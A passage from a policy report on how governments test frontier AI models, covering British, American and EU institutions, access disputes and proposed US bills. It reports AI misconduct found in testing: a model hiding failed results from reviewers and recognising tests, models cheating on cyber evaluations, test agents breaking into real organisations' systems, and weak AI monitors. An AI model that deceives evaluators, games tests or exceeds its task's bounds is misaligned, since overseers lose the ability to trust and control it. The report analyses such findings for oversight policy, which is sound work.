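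Parliament also had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee, which covers business and science, asked for one in July, and by its account nobody confirmed the request for almost two months. In September it wrote to AISI's director to ask for urgent arrangements (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The reorganisation may explain the delay. It also left the committee in an odd position, because the committee examines the business department and AISI now belongs to a different one.

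Dunlop calls the break-up of the science department a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government, a research group. The department could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's own digital services. Those services and the government's in-house team for building AI tools have moved to the culture department, so they are no longer in either of the departments the AI minister works for. Dunlop adds that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and that the digital service struggled to change other departments when it was last in the Cabinet Office.

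Most of this criticism concerns using AI, not testing it. Dunlop also concedes that the science department had little influence in its early days, which is the usual reason for moving work to the centre of government. But disruption could hurt AISI more than most teams, because its researchers could earn more elsewhere and so have less reason to tolerate it.

### Sharing an office with the AI Taskforce

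The chair of the AI Taskforce, a new body alongside AISI, answers to the prime minister, but the Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. By October, it was leading wider work on resilience to AI's dangers as well as promoting growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This dual role could make its staff more receptive to bad news from AISI's testers, but it also means that the people promoting AI help decide how worried the government should be about it.

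In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that many British regulators deal with some of AI's harms but that nobody coordinates their work. The Taskforce was only two months old, so this reflects the problem it inherited more than its performance.

Before Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, she was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office, she stepped back from those full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She had also advised Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. A senior member of AISI's staff was therefore advising the prime minister before AISI left the science department in July, so the move cannot fully explain its influence.

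Because Leung holds both posts, she can explain test results to Taskforce officials before they base a policy on a misreading. Her Taskforce job is security, not growth, which reduces the conflict of interest. The conflict would be most serious if AISI found a major weakness in an AI tool that the Taskforce was putting into hospitals. Leung would then be advising the Taskforce while serving as vice-chair of AISI, and no law would guarantee that the finding was made public.

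### More money, more staff and more findings than CAISI

AISI's budget is about eight times the regular funding of CAISI, the American centre. Other comparisons put the ratio at about six because they also count this year's share of CAISI's loan from a government technology fund. The lower ratio is a better guide to what each institute can spend this year, and the higher one to what each can count on later. Neither includes spending by the US intelligence agencies, which now do some of the testing in Washington.

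AISI also has a much larger staff, including, according to Narayan, over a hundred technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it recruited them despite paying less than private companies, and that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. AISI needs no legal powers to have influence through its free evaluation software, which is used by other governments' institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States.

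Transformer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models and CAISI with none. AISI's staff is three times the size of CAISI's, but that would not by itself explain the difference. However, the numbers are small, the developers choose what to mention, and some of CAISI's findings may be secret. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AISI finds vulnerabilities developers consider worth fixing, but weaker evidence that CAISI does not.

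AISI built most of this lead while it was in an ordinary department, so its money and expertise did not come from being close to the prime minister. Moving closer may bring it more. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provided another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement does not give AISI's share.

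### Seventeen days without American cooperation

AISI's staff and reputation were of little use when it lost access to new models. In September 2026 Burnham was asked in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

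The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, though judging by the earlier Anthropic model, AISI's difficulties seem to have begun before the White House's request became public. Trump's June order allows the US government 30 days for its entire review, so a 17-day gap could easily cause AISI to miss its chance to test a model before release.

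The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. Closeness to the prime minister may have helped, since only senior officials and ministers can easily take a dispute to the White House, but the Cabinet Office did not explain in the announcement who persuaded whom. AISI regained access because the US government agreed, and it could lose access again if the US government withdrew that agreement.

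The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access, of any power to stop a release, and of mandatory incident reporting. It said that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee thought the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable, and it did not want AISI to settle such disagreements. This is close to the Red Book's division between risk assessment and risk management.

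Ministers have avoided committing to a law on access. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, published in October, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The measures ministers later announced mostly concern cyber defences and incidents, and none would oblige a developer to give AISI a model.

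Narayan made a good argument for expert institutions in his speech. He said Britain's early child labour laws achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He is right that laws need inspectors, but the 1833 Act also gave its four inspectors a right to enter the mills, and AISI has no such right.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November 2026. They told him that nobody knows how to make sure an AI model always behaves as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that present safety methods will work on much more capable systems. They also worried that if AI companies keep handing their own research to AI, development could speed up just as people become less able to monitor it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter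 at length.

Some of the evidence came from AISI's own tests, which found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs. When checking transcripts with known safety violations, the model missed the violations in 19 per cent of cases, and in 51 per cent when it also saw a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. These misses matter because companies may want to use models to supervise other models. The letter also covered AISI's measurements of how quickly models are improving at hacking, which Woollacott (2026) summarises in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

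Other evidence came from the companies. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Nobody had independently audited either figure. For part of its warning to the prime minister about what happens inside these companies, AISI had to use numbers the companies had chosen to release.

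The next day, Burnham read members of parliament part of the letter. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

Supporters of putting testers at the centre of government can point to much in this episode. A technical warning reached the head of government without a department softening it, and he repeated its caveats. The warning was bleak even though it came four months after AISI joined the growth-minded Taskforce, which counts against the fear that the move would make AISI tone down bad news. By contrast, nobody outside the US government knows what CAISI told ministers' American counterparts before those officials took Fable offline.

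But Burnham was already receptive to such a warning. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he thought AI had probably helped the attackers. The letter also suited his aims, because it warned of a worldwide danger and he wanted to lead a worldwide response. He asked AISI to publish it, and his office released it about ten minutes after announcing his new policy. The timing suggests that the two offices planned the letter and the announcement together.

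The letter therefore shows that closeness to a leader can get experts a quick and accurate hearing when the leader wants one, but not what would happen to an unwelcome finding. A better test would be a report that a government AI project is unsafe, or a warning that arrives when the prime minister is trying to attract investment from the company concerned. AISI could still publish such a finding on its website, but publishing against a prime minister's wishes is much harder than publishing at his request.

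The hearing also produced little that binds developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluations. He ordered departments to review their cyber defences, but he could not order OpenAI to let AISI check its figures.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The European Commission can give orders of that kind. The EU's AI Act puts it in charge of overseeing general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and it does this through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

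Five articles contain most of the enforcement powers.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel, a group of outside experts, can send the Office an alert about a model | The panel must give reasons to suspect a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk group |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline |
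| 92 | The Office can evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | It must first consult a board of national representatives, and either lack enough information or be investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To require measures against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
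| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently |

Suppose a member of the scientific panel discovers that a model on sale in Europe can take over a hospital's network. The panel sends an alert, and the Commission demands the developer's test results. If these are inconclusive, the Office can examine the model itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the panel. Before requiring changes, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding. Otherwise, it can order the developer to fix the model or, in the worst case, recall it.

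A developer that refuses at any of these stages risks a fine, whereas refusing AISI carries none. Article 101 covers misleading answers and refusal to give access to a model, as well as breaches of the main rules. The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion, and a small company with a powerful model could still be fined up to €15 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

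These powers are strongest once a model is on the European market. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025 also promised to send the Office a report on each such model, normally by the time of its release. AISI can sometimes test a model before release, so its voluntary access is better for finding problems early, but the EU's law is better for forcing a company to deal with known ones.

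The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge their results, especially as developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, mainly on other matters, such as delaying the rules on high-risk uses of AI. The changes would also have given the Office more to supervise, including products that a developer builds on its own model.

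That would be a lot of work for a fairly small office. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and several of the Office's units promoted AI research and its use in industry. AISI has over a hundred technical experts for testing and research alone. The Commission can hire help, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety. Contractors can run tests, but the Office still needs people who can tell when a contractor or a developer is wrong. The FAA had far stronger powers over Boeing than the AI Office has over developers, but it certified the 737 MAX without understanding how the plane's new software worked.

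### An enforcer inside a political Commission

The main objection to the EU's arrangement is that the AI Office is not a separate agency. It is part of a department of the Commission, which is led by politicians nominated by national governments. These commissioners also want European companies to build and use more AI. The Office is responsible for both promoting and policing the technology, much as Britain's agriculture ministry once looked after both farmers and food safety.

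Trade makes the conflict worse. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, most of the leading developers are American, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European rules on technology. A fine on OpenAI could therefore lead to tariffs that cost European carmakers money. In September 2025 news agencies reported that the EU's trade commissioner had held up a competition fine on Google because of tariff talks with Washington. Within days the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion anyway. The case supports both sides, because politics influenced a decision about one company, but the law and the officials' investigation still led to a large penalty.

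The scientific panel is the Act's main protection against this. Its members must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. They can issue an alert without a commissioner's permission. No statute gives the staff of AISI or CAISI a similar power. But the Commission selects the panel's members, and it may decide not to act on an alert. Article 90 does not require the Office to publish the alert or explain its inaction to the public. The European Food Safety Authority, by contrast, publishes its opinions, so outsiders can see when the Commission departs from them.

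Defenders of the arrangement can reasonably reply that someone with political responsibility should decide whether to order a company to withdraw a model from a market of about 450 million people, because the economic effects would be large. The European Parliament can question commissioners, and a developer can challenge their decisions in court. The Red Book committee also warned that separate assessors may be slow and may misunderstand what decision-makers need. These points justify leaving the final decision to the Commission, but they do not justify letting the same officials control the evaluation and decide whether anyone else sees it.

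### What law and closeness would add to each other

If Britain had passed the law that Kyle promised, OpenAI and Anthropic could have cited a legal duty and a possible British fine in answering the White House in September. That might have been enough, because the White House was only asking. But it could have turned its request into an order. Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic in June covered every foreign national, which would include AISI's British testers. A company with its offices and most of its computers in the United States would almost certainly obey an American export control before a British testing law.

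The EU has more leverage than Britain because more customers live there, and it can make access to its market expensive for a company that refuses to cooperate. But like Britain, it cannot easily reach an unreleased model that exists only on American computers. Both depend partly on good relations with Washington for early access, and a prime minister or Commission president can do more to improve those relations than a testing agency can.

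Legal powers would help AISI more with getting information. A power like the one in Article 91 could let officials check the companies' figures on how much of their research AI now does, instead of repeating them. Such a power would also last, whereas Burnham's interest in AISI's warnings could end with a change of priorities or of prime minister. A successor could stop asking for letters without a vote in Parliament. In Koop and Hanretty's study of competition authorities, legal powers raised an authority's ratings about as much as independence did, which gives some reason to think that such powers improve a regulator's work as well as its standing.

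Closeness to government would give the EU AI Office influence over public services that the AI Act does not provide. The Act gives the Commission power over developers, but national governments run Europe's police forces and most of its hospitals. Burnham could start a review of every department's cyber defences in a day, whereas the Commission would have to persuade 27 governments to do the same. Legal power to restrict a dangerous model is more useful while the model is still on its developer's computers. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, a recall will achieve very little, and the remaining work is mostly patching systems and issuing warnings, which a government can do without legal power over the developer.

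## Whether testing can keep pace with capabilities

A government that wants to restrict a dangerous model before thousands of people download it must first find the danger, and AI keeps improving while officials look for it. Researchers have measured how fast AI is improving well enough to compare it with how fast governments act.

### How fast models improve

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete in 80 per cent of attempts had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, could handle 16-minute tasks. The two newest models in the study, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much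 better than even the faster trend predicted.

The estimate is rough, but five months is a fair round number. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have timed themselves on those six. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task. Without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length for them. But leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and other groups get similar results. AISI calculates 4.2 months for general software tasks from the data of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The research firm Lyptus found 5.7 months for hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

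More recent evidence shows no sign of a slowdown. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but the two newer OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards switched off, did so in every completed run.

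Task length is a better guide to how quickly a test or rule goes out of date than to how much harm to expect. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, because AISI's timed tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and real networks often have people defending them.

### How slowly governments move

If task length doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/5) in t months.

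| Process | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Review under Trump's June order | 30 days | 1.15 times |
| Review in an earlier draft of the order | 90 days | 1.5 times |
| Hiring a US federal employee | About 100 days | 1.6 times |
| Getting a top secret clearance | About 8 months | 3 times |
| Hiring someone, then getting the clearance | About a year | 5.3 times |
| Waiting for the AI law that Britain promised in November 2024 | 2 years so far | 28 times |
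| Writing a major US regulation | About 4 years | Almost 800 times |

The hiring time is the US government's own average for 2023, and the clearance time comes from official figures for 2024. GAO found in 2009 that sixteen rules it examined had taken about four years on average. The last row is only illustrative, because it extends a trend of about two years to about four. The general point does not depend on the exact trend, because task length would grow eightfold in two years even if it doubled only every eight months.

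A 30-day review is therefore fast enough, because the model will still be close to the best available when the review ends. The more pressing deadline comes from open models. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. When testers find a worrying skill in a closed model, the government may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill. That is long enough to warn hospitals and patch a lot of software, but not to recruit and security-clear a team or pass a law.

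Officials can assess how capable each model is, whether its safeguards work and whether to ask for a delay as the model comes up for testing. They need to settle other questions in advance, including the legal right to test, who may order a delay and for how long, what officials must publish, and which harms are serious enough to justify intervention. They also need to hire staff before they know exactly what those staff will test.

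### Where the delays arise

A new capability can go unnoticed for months, even inside the company that built the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. A coordinating office has no testers, so it would be even slower to notice such things by itself. It can hear quickly from well-placed outsiders, as the Treasury secretary did from Amazon in June, but it then needs specialists to work out whether the warning is serious.

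Specialist bodies are limited by how quickly they can build tests. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks (METR, 2026). AISI has the same difficulty with Zero Energy, a test that was too hard for one generation of models and too easy for the next, so it cannot show how much more the newest models could do. Shared methods also take time to develop. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. A central office can't write these tests, but it can find money for them and persuade intelligence agencies to lend staff who know how real attackers work.

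Running a finished test is usually quicker, if the testers have the model. For a closed model, they may need help from the centre of government, which can also obstruct testing, as the White House did when it interrupted AISI's access in September. CAISI doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download. It has evaluated two recent ones from the Chinese company Z.ai, and in July AISI posted a joint assessment with CAISI of another open model, Kimi K3. The halt on CAISI's publications was therefore less complete than the press reports suggested.

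Testing quickly has its own dangers. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, as was its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped allowing internet access as standard and tightened its security. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model got its score.

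A specialist body without legal powers cannot order a company to act, which delays the response when an order is needed. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after Fable's release, and neither CAISI nor AISI could have sent one. Specialist bodies can issue warnings without such powers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as AISI's results on Zero Energy. It advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains. The two bodies already worked together and did not need a decision from the prime minister to do this.

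### Models in use before release

The 30-day review in the June order comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, but the developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the company's models as of 15 July, covers one that only Anthropic used. That model, known only as Model 2, was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

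An unreleased model can still do harm. In July an OpenAI agent that was still being tested hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. This surprised OpenAI's officials, and in August the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A review tied to public release might have come too late to prevent the hack. Companies also increasingly delegate their own research to AI, so a flaw in a model used internally could affect how they build the next one.

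There is some precedent for assessing models earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) judged that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising than assessing each model at release. The EU's rules also apply at an earlier stage than the American review, because a developer must notify the Commission once a model's training reaches the computing threshold, but this notification does not give the AI Office a test result.

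Anthropic reviews its own models before internal use, but critics doubt that such reviews bind a company when they become inconvenient. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A government cannot rely on a safeguard that the company can rewrite, though Amodei may be right that fixed rules would age badly.

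### What faster testing cannot fix

Testing more often helps only if the tests can find the problem. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

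That last doubt matters most for governments. Suppose one in ten models has a dangerous hidden flaw, and a test wrongly flags one in ten sound models. If the test catches nine in ten flawed models, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it catches only two in ten, a pass lowers the chance to 9 per cent, a drop too small to be of much use. Running the weak test every week would not help much, because it would probably miss the same flaw each time.

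Models that recognise tests make it harder for testing to keep pace, since they may behave well only while they think someone is checking. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected a test when AISI evaluated it, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also lists the possibility that abilities will change suddenly as models get larger.

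Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of its report, so they may have missed evidence that would have reassured them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Still, if models are safe mainly because they are weak, there is less reason to think they are safe as they improve. CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office would all have this problem if they relied on the same methods, wherever they sat in government. Even with faster testing and more staff, they could still clear a dangerous model. Only better research into how models work and how to detect one that is hiding something would change that.

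### Five remedies and their costs

Continuous access would let testers follow a model through training instead of waiting for a finished one. Reviews of finished reports are slow. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report in May. Its review of the August report covered a different part, on AI that automates research, and appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report describes. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows about 1.7 times in 16 weeks.

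In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Outside scrutiny had already helped, because Anthropic found the January break-in while gathering records to share with METR. But evaluators who see everything may not be able to disclose it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank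 supervisors have legal authority. A legal right of access would address Gyges's last objection, though government testers who spend years inside a company could also grow too close to it.

Thresholds that trigger a review automatically would save officials from arguing about each model. Something like this has worked at OpenAI, which paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as X-Risk Daily reported. But somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, yet considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A trigger based on computing power is easier to check, but it measures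 only the size of the training run, and a model trained with less computing power may be just as dangerous. Any trigger set low enough to catch such models will also catch many harmless ones.

Standing emergency powers would let officials act within days under an existing law. US export controls partly provide such powers, though they were not designed for this purpose. When the government used them against Anthropic in June, most customers lost access to two models over a weakness that the company considered minor. A purpose-built law could be narrower. It might require written reasons for any restriction and end it automatically after two weeks unless a court or legislature agreed to extend it. A leader could still misuse those two weeks, for example to punish a company he disliked just before its main product launch.

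Automated testing is the only remedy that could speed up along with the models. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, far more than people could have read. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. However, an earlier automated search had missed the January case, and a reviewer built from the same model may share its blind spots. GPT-6.2 Astra also missed some known violations when AISI had it check transcripts, so human testers would still need to check a random sample of what automated review passes as harmless.

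Expiry dates would force governments to revisit rules before they become useless. A threshold that expires after one year would have to remain useful through roughly fivefold growth in task length, compared with 28-fold for one that lasts two years. The danger is that a rule expires before anyone renews it. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired in October 2025 during a government shutdown, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. Governments could reduce that risk by putting expiry dates on the thresholds but not on the legal power to test. Testers would then have to defend or replace each threshold every year, but they would keep their right to examine models even if politicians were late.

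## Dividing evaluation authority step by step

If thresholds expire every year, one body can propose new ones and another can approve them. India planned such a division in the AI governance guidelines that its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025. Under the guidelines, an AI Governance Group coordinates policy across ministries, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group, and an AI Safety Institute tests systems and helps write standards. The government had announced the institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies rather than a single laboratory. The ministry saw no need yet for a separate AI law, so although the guidelines separate advice from decisions, they give nobody new power to obtain a model or stop its release.

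### What Congress has proposed

American legislators have written stronger plans, but none is law. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would change the least. It would establish CAISI in statute, keep it within NIST, the standards institute, and let it test models under voluntary agreements. The bill's text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), denies the centre any power to regulate and would expire after five years.

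The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on private auditors. CAISI would license these auditors, and every developer of advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop models. Bullock, a lawyer, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it harmful on balance (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). On 23 July, the sponsors introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act, whose duties grow with the developer's size (Ripon Advance (2026), *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

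Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and three House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

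| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a release | Where the testers would sit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under this bill | NIST | A House committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors, with CAISI doing tests of its own | A court, if a federal or state attorney general asks | Private organisations, with CAISI in Commerce but outside NIST | A discussion draft, whose core became the FRONTIER Act |
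| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verification organisations | The federal government | Private organisations | A bill without its original Republican co-leader |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | The federal government, whose approval every advanced model would need | Private organisations | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | Inside the AI companies, on the government's payroll | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |

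The mildest bill, H.R. 9363, has the widest support. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none. But none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

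All five proposals leave the overseer in the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War departments for that reason, according to Transformer. H.R. 9363 allows but does not require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. A separate Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the Energy Department the evaluator and give it 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

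### Setting thresholds

Neither testers nor elected leaders should set a threshold alone, because testers know what a score means but elected leaders have to decide how much danger the public should accept. The technical body is better placed to draft the threshold, since it can work out, for example, how many steps of a network attack a model must complete before it gives an amateur real help. The policy office should then adopt the figure or send it back with reasons, because the safety margin is partly a value judgement.

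Executive Order 14409 gives this job to an intelligence agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside the agency has the expertise to catch a mistake. The order is less explicit about who judges models than about who sets the standard, but it names no other judge.

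The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint some federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term agreements that restrict their other work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to how the government approves cloud computing services.

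The Federation admits that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. In a 30-day review, a week spent handing over the work would still take up nearly a quarter of the time. It also does not address a possible conflict of interest. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that depends on defence contracts might criticise a developer's model freely but hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. NIST could appoint the assessors instead.

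Some of the bills leave thresholds to the companies. Under the Great American AI Act draft, large developers would write and publish their own, and Hashim and colleagues note that the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Developers learn about their models before anyone else and can revise a threshold quickly, but they can also loosen one just before a model crosses it. In September, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government set the standards (ARI, 2026), as it would under the SAFE AI Act.

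H.R. 9363 would give CAISI's director 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems that matter for security, which the director could update later. The director would have to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the cybersecurity agency CISA. This procedure is useful because developers and outside researchers could debate the definition in public, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified threshold. Officials could still keep the exact tests secret.

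### Obtaining access

AISI's loss of access in September is a reason to involve the centre of government, but a prime minister's help lasts only while two governments are on good terms. A technical body needs its own legal right to examine models. The centre can then concentrate on problems that domestic law cannot resolve, such as a foreign government's objections.

That right should cover models that only the developer's staff use and late changes to a model that testers have already seen. Of the American proposals, the SAFE AI draft comes closest, with tests both before a company uses a model internally and before release. Its evaluators would work inside the companies. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, though his own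 bill relies on private organisations.

Companies will reasonably want confidentiality in return, but H.R. 9363 offers them too much of it. No government, federal or local, could use information that a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. Suppose a company lends CAISI a model without safeguards, and the testers find that it can shut down a hospital's network. The company's lawyers could argue that the Commerce Department may not use that finding to restrict the model, because the bill does not make clear whether a test result counts as information the company shared. Congress could protect the company's code and trade secrets while stating that officials may act on test results.

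### Designing tests

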